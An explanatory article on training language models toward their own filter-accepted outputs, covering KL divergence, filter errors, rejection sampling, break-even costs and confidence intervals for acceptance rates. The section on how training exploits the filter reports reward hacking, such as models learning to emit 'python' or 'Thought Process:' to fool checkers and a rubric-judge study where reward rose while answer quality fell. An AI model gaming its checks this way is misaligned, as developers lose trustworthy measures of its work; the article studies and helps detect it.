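# Fine-tuning a language model toward its own filtered outputs, and measuring how many outputs pass

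## The filtered distribution as a training target

Fine-tuning a language model toward its own filtered outputs means training it further so that more of its outputs pass an automatic test, without otherwise changing how it writes. The test might be a compiler run on a Python function or a proof checker run on a proof. The practice developed in research on controlled text generation. The same problem is now central to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard way to improve models at mathematics and programming by rewarding answers that a checking program accepts.

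A high pass rate alone is a poor goal. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2021) remark in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* that a model can reach 100% by producing one passing sentence over and over. A developer who wants more than a high pass rate also has to decide how the model should divide its probability among the passing outputs. One option is the filtered distribution, which keeps these outputs in the same proportions in which the original model produced them.

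### From tokens to the probability of a text

A language model generates text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute one number for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those numbers into probabilities that sum to one. A program draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process until it draws a special end-of-text token. Models that work this way are called autoregressive.

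The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a model gives "Rain" probability 0.2 as the first token, "fell" 0.05 after "Rain", and the end-of-text token 0.1 after "Rain fell", then the complete text "Rain fell" has probability 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001. For long texts the product becomes very small, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

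Here, a is the base model, meaning the model before the training in question, and a(y) is the probability it gives to output y. It is both a sampler and a distribution over all possible texts. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out that many distributions have a formula for the probability of every text but no sampler that draws from them token by token. The filtered distribution is one of them.

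### The filter and the acceptance rate

A filter b is a yes-or-no test that applies only to complete outputs, with b(y) = 1 if the output y passes and 0 if it fails. A model's acceptance rate (AR) is the probability that an output drawn from it passes, and it varies widely with the filter. In *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) found that about 40% of the Python functions written by the model GPT-Neo compiled. Only 0.6% of a small translation model's outputs passed a filter that required English number words to be translated as digits ("two" as "2" rather than the model's usual "deux").

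The filtered distribution g sets the probability of every failing output to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to one:

g(y) = a(y)b(y)/Z, where Z = Σ a(y)b(y), summed over all outputs.

The scaling constant Z has a plain meaning. Since b(y) is 1 for passing outputs and 0 for the others, the sum adds up exactly the probabilities of the outputs that pass, and that total is the base model's acceptance rate. A model with only four possible outputs makes this concrete:

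| Output | a(y) | b(y) | a(y)b(y) | g(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | Z = 0.20 | 1.00 |

Rejection sampling is a simple way to draw from g without any training. It draws an output from the base model, discards it if it fails the filter, and repeats until one passes. The chance of returning C on the first draw is 0.15. The chance of failing once and then returning C is 0.80 × 0.15, then 0.80² × 0.15 for two failures, and so on. The series sums to 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, which is g(C). The same sum works for any passing output and any filter with Z above zero. Each kept output takes 1/Z draws on average, which is five in the example and would be ten thousand if one output in ten thousand passed the filter.

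The sources use other names for g. Kim and colleagues call it the gold model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) writes it as p with an asterisk and calls it the filtered model. Z is often called the "partition function", a term from physics.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. For distributions p and q over the same outputs,

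KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)],

where the sum runs over the outputs that p can produce. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The quantity is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. One can read it as an average: draw outputs from p and ask how much more probable each one is under p than under q, on a logarithmic scale. Because the draws come from p, swapping the two distributions changes the answer.

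We write a′ for the model after fine-tuning toward g. The forward KL, KL(g‖a′), averages over what the target produces and grows large when a′ gives little probability to outputs that g produces. The reverse KL, KL(a′‖g), averages over what the trained model produces. It is infinite if a′ can produce even one failing output y, because g(y) = 0 is then in the denominator.

Two candidate models for the four-output example show how forward and reverse KL differ. The first draws from g 99 times in 100 and from the base model once. It passes 99.2% of the time, with C and D in the same ratio as in g, and its forward KL is 0.008 nats, but its reverse KL is infinite. The second always outputs C. Its reverse KL is only log(1/0.75) = 0.29 nats even though it never produces D, while its forward KL is infinite.

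Real language models resemble the first candidate. Softmax never gives a token probability exactly zero, so a trained model can always produce some failing output, and Dymetman concludes that reverse KL to g cannot serve as a training objective for any standard autoregressive model. Forward KL can, but it sometimes places a model that passes more often further from the target. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three outputs, where the target assigns 0.5 to each of the two that pass. An untrained model that gives all three outputs equal probability passes 66% of the time and has a forward KL of 0.42. A model with probabilities 0.8 and 0.1 on the two passing outputs passes 90% of the time but has a forward KL of 0.57. Whether this ranking is right depends on how much the user minds losing variety.

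### Why this target and not another

Every distribution that puts all its probability on passing outputs has an acceptance rate of 1. If two or more outputs pass, infinitely many distributions do this, and a score that counts only passes cannot rank them. Dymetman takes this tie as the basic defect of binary rewards. The usual way to break the tie is to choose the distribution that changes the base model least, which is g.

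The proof is short. Let p be any distribution under which every output passes. On passing outputs a(y) = Z·g(y), directly from the definition of g, so

KL(p‖a) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/(Z·g(y))] = KL(p‖g) − log Z.

The term −log Z does not depend on p. The other term, KL(p‖g), is at least zero and reaches zero only when p = g. So g, and nothing else, minimises KL(p‖a) among distributions that always pass. Setting p = g gives the size of the minimum, KL(g‖a) = −log Z. In the four-output example that is −log 0.20 = 1.61 nats. Here are three distributions that always pass:

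| Distribution | C | D | KL(p‖a) | KL(p‖g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 0.14 |
| C only | 1.00 | 0 | 1.90 | 0.29 |

The two KL columns differ by 1.61 in every row, as the identity requires.

A model whose outputs always pass must therefore diverge from the base model by at least −log Z, however it is trained. Khalifa and colleagues used filters that require a given word somewhere in the text. "US" appeared in about 7 of every 1,000 texts from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, so the minimum divergence is 5.0 nats. For "amusing", which appeared in 6 of every 100,000, it is 9.7 nats. These figures measure only how rare passing outputs are. Containing "amusing" doesn't make a text worse, so a large divergence from the base model is not in itself evidence of damage.

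### What g preserves

For any two outputs y and y′ that both pass, Z cancels:

g(y′)/g(y) = a(y′)/a(y).

C was three times as likely as D before filtering and still is afterward. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the base model assigns "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times the probability of the same sentence with "Africa". If both sentences pass the filter, the ratio under g is still 100. They conclude that g does not distort the model's knowledge and reasoning over the outputs that pass.

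The filtered distribution g preserves the base model's probability ratio between any two passing outputs, whether or not that ratio was right. If the base model favoured Africa, g would favour Africa by the same factor, unless the filter checks geography. However, the proportions of whole classes of output can change. Suppose A and C are formal in tone while B and D are casual. The base model is formal 65% of the time and g is formal 75% of the time, although the ratio between any two passing outputs is the same. For the same reason, a filter for the word "trophy" will increase the share of outputs about sport. The distribution of opening words also shifts, because g gives more probability to openings that tend to lead to a pass. An autoregressive model would have to learn to predict which openings those are, which is one reason training rarely reaches g exactly.

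*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) argues for giving every correct output equal probability instead of keeping the base model's ratios. One argument is robustness. If a limited number of correct outputs stop working after training, equal shares keep the most probability on the remaining ones in the worst case. For example, losing C leaves g with 0.25 and equal shares with 0.50. This argument has some force for mathematics problems with a handful of distinct solution strategies, and the paper's analysis of how training loses solutions treats each output as a cluster of answers that share a strategy. The argument applies poorly to free text, because most strings that contain the word "amazing" are gibberish, and equal shares would give each of them as much weight as a good sentence. The base model's ratios carry information about fluency that a yes-or-no filter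 doesn't provide beyond its one test.

Training can move probability from failing outputs to passing ones, and it can change the shares among the passing ones. It helps to distinguish these effects whichever target one prefers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) counts the first as ordinary learning and reserves "collapse" for a substantial narrowing among valid solutions. The paper measures that narrowing with an effective number of solution types, the exponential of the entropy of their shares. If C and D are different types of solution, this number is 1.75 for both the base model's passing outputs and g, since the shares are the same. It would be 2 if the shares were equal and 1 if the model only output C.

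### One target for each prompt

Most models answer prompts, and whether an answer passes often depends on the prompt. A translation that contains "2" is right only if the source sentence had a "two" in it. Korbak and colleagues handle this by giving every prompt x its own filtered distribution and its own constant:

g(y|x) = a(y|x)b(y,x)/Z(x).

Everything above then applies to each prompt separately. Z(x) is the base model's acceptance rate on prompt x, and the overall acceptance rate is the average of Z(x) over prompts. A single model has to be trained toward all of these targets, so Korbak and colleagues minimise the forward KL averaged over prompts.

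Sets of prompts with the same overall acceptance rate can have different averages of −log Z(x). Suppose two prompts are equally common, an easy one with Z = 0.39 and a hard one with Z = 0.01. The overall acceptance rate is 0.20, as in the four-output example, but the average of −log Z(x) is 2.77 nats instead of 1.61, and most of it comes from the hard prompt. Pooling the outputs would also change the target. If both prompts are sampled equally and all passing outputs are pooled, the pool will contain, on average, 39 answers to the easy prompt for each answer to the hard one, whereas the targets g(y|x) leave the mix of prompts unchanged. If the base model never passes on some prompt, Z(x) is zero and the formula divides by zero, so that prompt has no filtered distribution to train toward.

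### Constraints on proportions

Some requirements apply only to outputs as a group. Khalifa and colleagues wanted half of the short biographies written by a version of GPT-2 to be about women, but only 7.4% were. No filter can express this requirement, because no single biography of a man violates it.

Their framework covers both kinds of requirement by stating them as averages. Let φ(y) be 1 if biography y is of a woman and 0 otherwise, and require that φ average 0.5 under the target. A filter is the special case in which b must average 1, since zeros and ones average to 1 only when every output passes. The target is again the distribution closest to the base model, in KL(p‖a), among those that meet the requirement. For proportions it takes an exponential form:

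p(y) ∝ a(y) exp(λφ(y)),

with one such term in the exponent for each feature if there are several. The number λ sets the strength of the correction. To find it, Khalifa and colleagues draw samples from the base model, weight each by the exponential factor, and adjust λ until the weighted averages come out close to the required values.

With a single yes-or-no feature, λ can be calculated by hand. Raising the share of women's biographies from 7.4% to 50% means multiplying the weight of each one by 0.926/0.074, or about 12.5, so λ is about 2.5. Relative probabilities within each gender stay the same. The divergence from the base model is 0.65 nats, compared with 2.60 for a filter that accepts only women's biographies. As the required share approaches 100%, λ grows without limit and the exponential form approaches the filtered distribution.

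Khalifa and colleagues then trained a model toward the 50% target, and the share of biographies about women reached 35.6% according to their text, or 36.7% according to their results table. In a mixed case, they required every biography to be about a scientist and half to be about women. The share about scientists rose from 1.2% to 74.7%, and the share about women rose from 7.4% to 28.8%. The target distributions meet the stated proportions up to a small estimation error, so nearly all of the shortfall arises because training did not fully reach those distributions.

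## Choosing the filter and deciding whether to train

The filter defines the training target, so its mistakes become part of g. It also determines the base acceptance rate, which is the main factor in whether to train or just draw more outputs from the base model and discard the failures.

### Kinds of filter and what they cost

A string match is the fastest filter. Kim and colleagues accept a 30-token text from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, if it contains "amazing". A compiler is nearly as fast. In *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) used a routine from Python's standard library that checks whether text is syntactically valid code. It doesn't run the function, so code that passes may still crash or return the wrong value. Their base model, a small GPT-2 trained on Python functions, passed 56% of the time.

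Unit tests run the program on selected inputs, so they miss any bug that those inputs don't trigger. Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of automatic filters in *Checking the Checkers* and report that the original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accept 15.3% of base-model samples that a larger test suite rejects, although on inspection only about half of such samples were wrong. Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key tend instead to reject correct answers, because "0.5" may not match "1/2". In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86–93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35–58% of correct answers.

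A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof. This shows that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. In one pipeline that Gupta and Joshi cite, a program also translated the answers into formal statements, and only 84.5% of the accepted answers were right.

Qualities such as tone or helpfulness need a learned filter, either a classifier that scores each text or a language model prompted to act as a judge. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that program checks take almost no compute and return the same result every time, while learned filters need a second model running alongside the first. According to Gupta and Joshi, a small model that checks only the outputs a rule has rejected adds 6% to each training step, while one combination of rules and a model verifier added 25.7% to training time. *Budget-aware Test-time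 Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) finds that models that only output a score are more practical under realistic budgets than models that write out an assessment.

A judge model that samples its verdict may accept a text one time and reject it the next. Then b(y) has no fixed value, and the accepted outputs follow a(y)r(y)/Z, where r(y) is the judge's probability of accepting y. Fixing the judge's version, prompt and random choices before training gives b(y) a fixed value.

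### Setting a classifier's threshold

A threshold turns a score into a filter, with b(y) = 1 if the score of y exceeds the threshold. Suppose a classifier scores outputs A, B, C and D from the earlier example at 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99.

| Threshold | Accepted outputs | Z | Their shares under g | −log Z (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | B, C, D | 0.50 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | C, D | 0.20 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.61 |
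| 0.95 | D | 0.05 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Each threshold defines a different target, so acceptance rates and divergences from runs with different thresholds are not comparable. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues had a GPT-2 model tuned on short stories continue gloomy openings, and accepted a story if a classifier gave its last sentence a "joy" probability above 0.98. The base acceptance rate was 0.005, which puts the minimum divergence at 5.3 nats. A looser threshold would have been easier to meet but would have allowed less cheerful endings.

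A score of 0.98 doesn't mean that 98% of readers would find the ending happy, unless someone has checked the scores against readers. A sensible procedure is to label a sample of base-model outputs by hand and choose the lowest threshold at which enough of the accepted outputs are good. A stricter threshold requires more draws and removes good outputs from g.

### How filter errors affect the accepted outputs

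Let q be the share of base-model outputs that are truly good, u the share of good outputs that the filter accepts, and f the share of bad outputs that it accepts. Then

Z = qu + (1 − q)f,

and the share of accepted outputs that are truly good, called the precision, is qu/Z. The table below sets u at 95%.

| Truly good outputs (q) | Z if f = 5% | Precision if f = 5% | Z if f = 0.1% | Precision if f = 0.1% |
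|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 95% | 0.48 | 99.9% |
| 5% | 0.095 | 50% | 0.048 | 98% |
| 0.5% | 0.055 | 9% | 0.0057 | 83% |

A filter that correctly classifies 95% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones works reasonably well when good outputs are common. But when only one output in 200 is good, over nine-tenths of the outputs that pass are bad, because bad outputs so heavily outnumber good ones. Developers usually consider training when few outputs pass, which is also when false positives matter most.

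Learned judges can be much worse than 95%. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) used eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, picking a judge at random for each call. They accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. If a tenth of a model's answers were correct, judges with these acceptance rates would pass 55% of all answers, and only 17% of those would be correct.

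Drawing more outputs doesn't reduce the share of false positives, since rejection sampling returns them in the proportion the filter lets through. Polling more judges doesn't always help either. A majority vote of nine calls slightly raised the acceptance rate for wrong MATH-500 answers, to 53.4%, because a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a nine-call vote cut wrong acceptances by a quarter.

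False negatives lower Z, so it takes more draws to collect the same number of passing outputs. They can also change what the model learns to write. If an answer checker rejects every decimal, g contains no decimals, and training will stop the model from writing them. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English.

### How training exploits the filter

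In the table's middle row with f = 5%, a model that matched g exactly would raise the pass rate from 9.5% to 100%, while the share of truly good outputs would rise from 5% to 50%. The other half would be false positives, but precision would be no worse than among the base model's accepted outputs, because g preserves their proportions.

Training can also make the model worse by teaching it to fool the filter. A method that rewards only passing rewards a false positive as much as a good output, and a trick that fools the filter on many prompts may be easier to learn than the task. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which the answer checker accepted any response containing "python". The trained model got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. In another study they cite,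 which used a language model as the judge, 94% of outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:".

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to answer medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini judged each answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of three stronger models, which played no part in training, judged the same answers against the same criteria. None of these judges had a planted flaw. Before training, GPT-4o-mini and the panel's majority agreed on 83% of medical judgments.

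As training went on, the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising while the panel's plateaued. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. The rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions, with no upward trend.

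The experiment used reinforcement learning on a graded reward, so it doesn't show how fast training toward g would exploit the same judge. The panel is not ground truth, though requiring all three members to reject a criterion makes the count conservative. The HealthBench decline is good evidence that the gap reflected worse answers and not just disagreement between judges.

Not every faulty filter leads to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared code models trained against ordinary unit tests with models trained against stricter ones, using five random seeds for each. After 400 steps, the models trained against stricter tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on held-out problems (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Each false positive rewarded a specific wrong program on a specific task, so the model had little to generalise from. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the error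 rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the error. This also explains why *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based verifiers do better than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers to mathematics problems but are easier to exploit during training.

### Checking for exploitation

One can check the filter by measuring its precision before and after training, using human labels or a second filter not used in training. One draws outputs from the base and trained models, keeps those the training filter accepts, and labels a sample from each model without revealing which model wrote them. The acceptance rate times the precision gives the rate of outputs that both pass and are good. Suppose acceptance rises from 9.5% to 80% while precision falls from 50% to 10%. Passing outputs become more than eight times as common, but good passing outputs rise only from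 4.75% to 8% of all outputs.

Measuring the filter's error rates on the base model's outputs is not enough. Iyengar found that the basic tests of HumanEval, another programming benchmark, accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. These are separate models, not stages of one training run, but training may similarly make a model's mistakes harder to detect. With scored filters, Iyengar could remove a similar effect by choosing a new threshold for each model. During training toward g, however, changing the threshold also changes what the model is being trained to do.

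The second filter also has to test something the first one leaves out. When Korbak and colleagues rewarded a model only for code that compiled, it wrote mostly one-line functions. A second compiler would have accepted these too, since they did compile. Other measurements showed that the functions were shorter and simpler than the base model's and used a narrower range of tokens, and that the model had moved far from both the base model and g. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar problem even with their stronger training judge. Judges using the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges asked about overall quality without the list preferred the base model.

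### Sampling without training

Rejection sampling from the base model follows g exactly without any training. It needs 1/AR draws on average per accepted output, which is about 435 for "amazing" and 200 for the happy endings. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that there is no guarantee on how many draws a single accepted output will need. With "amazing", one accepted output in twenty would take more than about 1,300 draws. Running draws in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total compute.

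Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, reduce the waste for filters that can detect when an opening has no valid continuation. Their program records each such opening and subtracts its probability from later draws. In their small example, valid outputs are sums such as 1+0+1. After drawing the invalid 0++, the program rules out that opening and every other illegal token it could have drawn along the way. This removes about seven times as much wasted probability as ruling out the failed opening alone. Only failing outputs lose probability, so the accepted ones still follow g exactly. In some tests on generating inputs for software testing, the simpler method still rejected over 99% of draws after 1,000 samples, while theirs was rejecting 70–95% after 100. The gain depends on having a filter that works on unfinished text, such as a grammar. A classifier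 that reads the last sentence of a story can't be applied until the story is finished.

Prompting is another option. Asking for the word "amazing" raises the acceptance rate at no training cost, but the outputs differ substantially from g.

### Masking and forcing tokens

Masking sets the probability of forbidden next tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Masking with a grammar can ensure that every finished output is valid and usually takes only one draw, but it changes the relative probabilities of the valid outputs.

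Suppose a model starts with X or Y, each with probability 0.5. After X it finishes validly 90% of the time, and after Y only 10%. The base probabilities of the two valid outputs are 0.45 and 0.05, so g gives them 0.90 and 0.10. Masking leaves the first token's probabilities unchanged, since either choice can still lead to a valid output, and then forces the valid ending. Both outputs therefore get 0.50. The forward KL from g to the masked distribution is 0.37 nats.

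In the general formula from *AdapTrack* (2025), masking divides an output's base probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step, so the outputs that needed the most correction gain the most. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that sampling from g requires weighting each token by its chance of eventually leading to a pass. In the example, these weights are 0.9 for X and 0.1 for Y, which restores the nine-to-one ratio. The weights are usually unknown for a real model and filter. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) partly addresses this by estimating the probability discarded at each step so that a later resampling stage can correct for it.

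Forcing a required token can distort the distribution even more. Kim and colleagues built a sampler, s, that draws 29 tokens from the base model and, if "amazing" has not yet appeared, makes it the 30th. Every output passes, but KL(g‖s) is 6.06 nats. The base model's divergence from g is −log 0.0023 = 6.07 nats, so by this measure s is barely closer to g than the base model is.

If the word appears naturally within the first 29 tokens, s does not intervene, so s(y) = a(y). Under the target, g(y) = a(y)/Z. The sampler therefore falls short of g by the factor Z on each of these texts, and each contributes

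log [g(y)/s(y)] = −log Z = 6.07

to the average. The remaining case is a text where the word first appears as the last token. Let c be the base model's probability of choosing it there. Forcing raises that probability to 1, so s(y) = a(y)/c and the contribution is −log Z + log c, which is lower. (This assumes that only the forced token can complete the word at that position.) Few texts in g have their first "amazing" in the last place, so the average stays close to 6.07.

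About 99.8% of the sampler's probability goes to texts that would not otherwise have contained the word and now end with it abruptly. Such texts are rare in g. For comparison, Kim and colleagues' best trained model, with failing outputs discarded, was 0.63 nats from g.

### When training pays for itself

Training uses a fixed number of draws at the start and then saves some on every accepted output. If it uses B draws and raises the acceptance rate from AR₀ to AR₁, the break-even number of accepted outputs is

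n = B / (1/AR₀ − 1/AR₁).

Kim and colleagues used 800,000 draws to raise the acceptance rate for "amazing" from 0.0023 to 0.416. This reduced the average number of draws per accepted output from 435 to 2.4, so training saves draws overall only after about 1,850 accepted outputs. The base model would have produced about 1,840 accepted outputs from the same 800,000 draws, all distributed exactly as g, so training isn't worthwhile for someone who needs only a thousand.

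For the happy endings, training used 1.5 million draws and raised the pass rate from 0.005 to 0.306, so it breaks even after about 7,600 accepted outputs. With the Python compiler, the base rate is already 0.56, so even perfect training would save only 0.79 draws per accepted output, and it would take about a million accepted outputs to recover a budget of 800,000 draws.

These figures leave out the computation used for gradients, unsuccessful runs, and evaluation. Kim and colleagues also drew about a million more outputs from the base model to estimate distances from g, and counting those raises the "amazing" figure from 1,850 to about 4,300. If every draw goes through the filter once, both in training and in use, running the filter doesn't change the break-even number, because it raises the computation that training requires and the computation it saves by the same factor. Training makes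 sense for some uses regardless of the break-even number. Korbak and colleagues point out that interactive code completion cannot easily rely on a filter that needs the finished text.

With many prompts, the average acceptance rate can understate how many draws it takes to get an accepted output for each prompt. In the earlier example, an easy prompt had Z = 0.39 and a hard one had Z = 0.01, for an overall rate of 0.20. That rate implies five draws per accepted output, but the easy prompt takes 2.6 draws on average and the hard one takes 100, for a mean of 51.3. If training made every output for the easy prompt pass and left the hard prompt unchanged, the overall rate would rise to 0.505, but the mean number of draws would fall only to 50.5. The break-even calculation should therefore use the average of 1/Z(x) over the prompts the model will receive in use.

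## Measuring an acceptance rate

The break-even point for training and the minimum divergence −log Z both depend on an acceptance rate that has to be estimated by sampling. One first fixes the prompts, the temperature, any truncation of the token probabilities, the length limit and the filter version, then draws n outputs and runs the filter on each. If the filter accepts c of them, the estimate is c/n, reported with an interval.

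An evaluation should fix the number of draws in advance. If a program instead stops at its first accepted output and reports one divided by the number of draws, the reported rates for a model with a true rate of 0.5 will average 0.69, because half of the runs accept the first output and give a rate of 1.

"Acceptance rate" means something else in speculative decoding, where a large model accepts or rejects individual tokens that a smaller model proposes. *D-REAL* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is about speculative decoding.

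### Sampling settings

The sampling program divides the model's logits by the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a lower one moves probability toward tokens that were already likely. Truncation removes unlikely tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p.

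At temperature 1 without truncation, the program produces each text y with probability exactly a(y), so the acceptance rate is Z. Kim and colleagues sampled this way because top-k and nucleus sampling distort the model's distribution. Any other setting replaces a with a different distribution, which has its own acceptance rate and its own filtered distribution. The four-output model from earlier shows the effect if each output is a single token and only C and D pass:

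| Setting | A | B | C | D | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.068 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 | 0.158 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lower temperature cuts the acceptance rate by two-thirds and makes C nine times as likely as D instead of three times. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.75 gives an acceptance rate of zero, although a fifth of the model's own outputs pass. If A and B had been the passing outputs, all three changes would have raised the rate. A developer whose finished product will use nucleus sampling should also measure the rate under that setting, because that rate predicts how many draws users will wait for. But its negative logarithm is not the divergence between g and the base model's own distribution.

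Some evaluators lower the temperature to make results more repeatable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this, using an example with true-or-false questions. Suppose the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions, so its average score is 2/3. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets right the three-quarters of questions where that chance was above 1/2. Its score rises to 3/4, although the model hasn't changed. The variance between questions also grows about fivefold, and sampling more answers per question can't reduce it.

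The acceptance rate also depends on the length limit. The rate of 0.0023 for "amazing" applies to texts of 30 tokens. If the word were equally likely at every position, a limit of 60 would nearly double the rate. With programs and proofs, an output that hits the limit usually fails because it is incomplete, so a tight limit rejects long correct answers. Training can then raise the acceptance rate merely by shortening outputs. Reporting the share of outputs that reach the limit, before and after training, would show whether this happened.

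### Intervals for a single rate

If the draws are independent, the standard error of c/n is

SE = √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n], where p̂ = c/n.

The usual 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × SE. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed. The approximation is inaccurate when few outputs pass or few fail. If none pass, for example, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

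Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true value. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions, with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They also found that ordinary bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, were too narrow on small samples.

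Even with a large n, the normal approximation is poor if few outputs pass, because its accuracy depends on the number that pass. At a true rate of 0.0023, the normal interval from 1,000 draws contains the true rate about 90% of the time. Nearly all the misses are runs in which no output passes.

The Wilson interval works better. For each candidate rate p, it uses the standard error that p itself would imply, and it includes every p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96√[p(1 − p)/n]. Solving for p gives, with z = 1.96,

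[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The exact interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, uses binomial probabilities directly. It includes every p that gives at least a 2.5% chance of c or more acceptances and at least a 2.5% chance of c or fewer. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, and usually more often, so it tends to be wide. Here are the three intervals for 1,000 draws:

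| Accepted | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.0038 | 0 to 0.0037 |
| 2 | −0.0008 to 0.0048 | 0.0005 to 0.0073 | 0.0002 to 0.0072 |
| 416 | 0.385 to 0.447 | 0.386 to 0.447 | 0.385 to 0.447 |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, and consider the exact interval too conservative. But their test averages over all true rates, most of which are far from zero. When the true rate is just under 0.00018, the Wilson interval from 1,000 draws contains it only 84% of the time. The exact interval is therefore safer for a filter that accepts almost nothing. The binomtest function in the Python library SciPy computes both the Wilson and exact intervals.

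### How many draws a rare filter needs

Suppose a developer tests Gemma-2B on the "amazing" filter with 1,000 draws. The expected number of accepted outputs is 2.3, and the chance of getting none is 0.9977¹⁰⁰⁰, or one in ten. If two pass, the exact confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 0.0002 to 0.0072. Training then raises the rate to 0.416. Given that interval, the improvement could be anywhere from 58-fold to 1,700-fold, while the true figure is about 180-fold. The same interval puts the minimum divergence, −log Z, between 4.9 and 8.3 nats.

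The relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the rate, is √[(1 − p)/(np)]. When passes are rare, this is close to one over the square root of the number of accepted outputs. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 accepted outputs, or about 43,000 draws at a rate of 0.0023. Even then, the 95% interval would extend about 20% of the estimated rate on either side of the estimate.

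| Filter | Base rate | Draws for a 10% relative error | Chance that 1,000 draws yield no pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python compiler | 0.56 | 79 | Almost 0 |
| Happy ending | 0.005 | 19,900 | 0.7% |
| "amazing" | 0.0023 | 43,400 | 10% |
| "amusing" | 0.00006 | 1.7 million | 94% |

Kim and colleagues drew about a million texts to estimate distances from g, and around 2,300 of them contained "amazing". The relative error in the rate is therefore about 2%, which leads to an error of only 0.02 nats in −log Z. When training pushes the rate close to 1, failures become the rare events, and the same reasoning applies to them.

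### Rates that differ between prompts

Suppose there are M prompts with n draws for each. The overall estimate is the average of the M per-prompt rates. Its uncertainty depends on whether the aim is to know the rate on these particular prompts or on the wider population of prompts they came from. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance for the population:

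Var = (τ² + w/n)/M.

Here τ² is the variance of the true rates between prompts, and w is the average of p(1 − p) over prompts, which measures the randomness of single draws. Drawing more outputs per prompt shrinks only the term containing w. If the set of prompts is fixed, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty, so τ² drops out.

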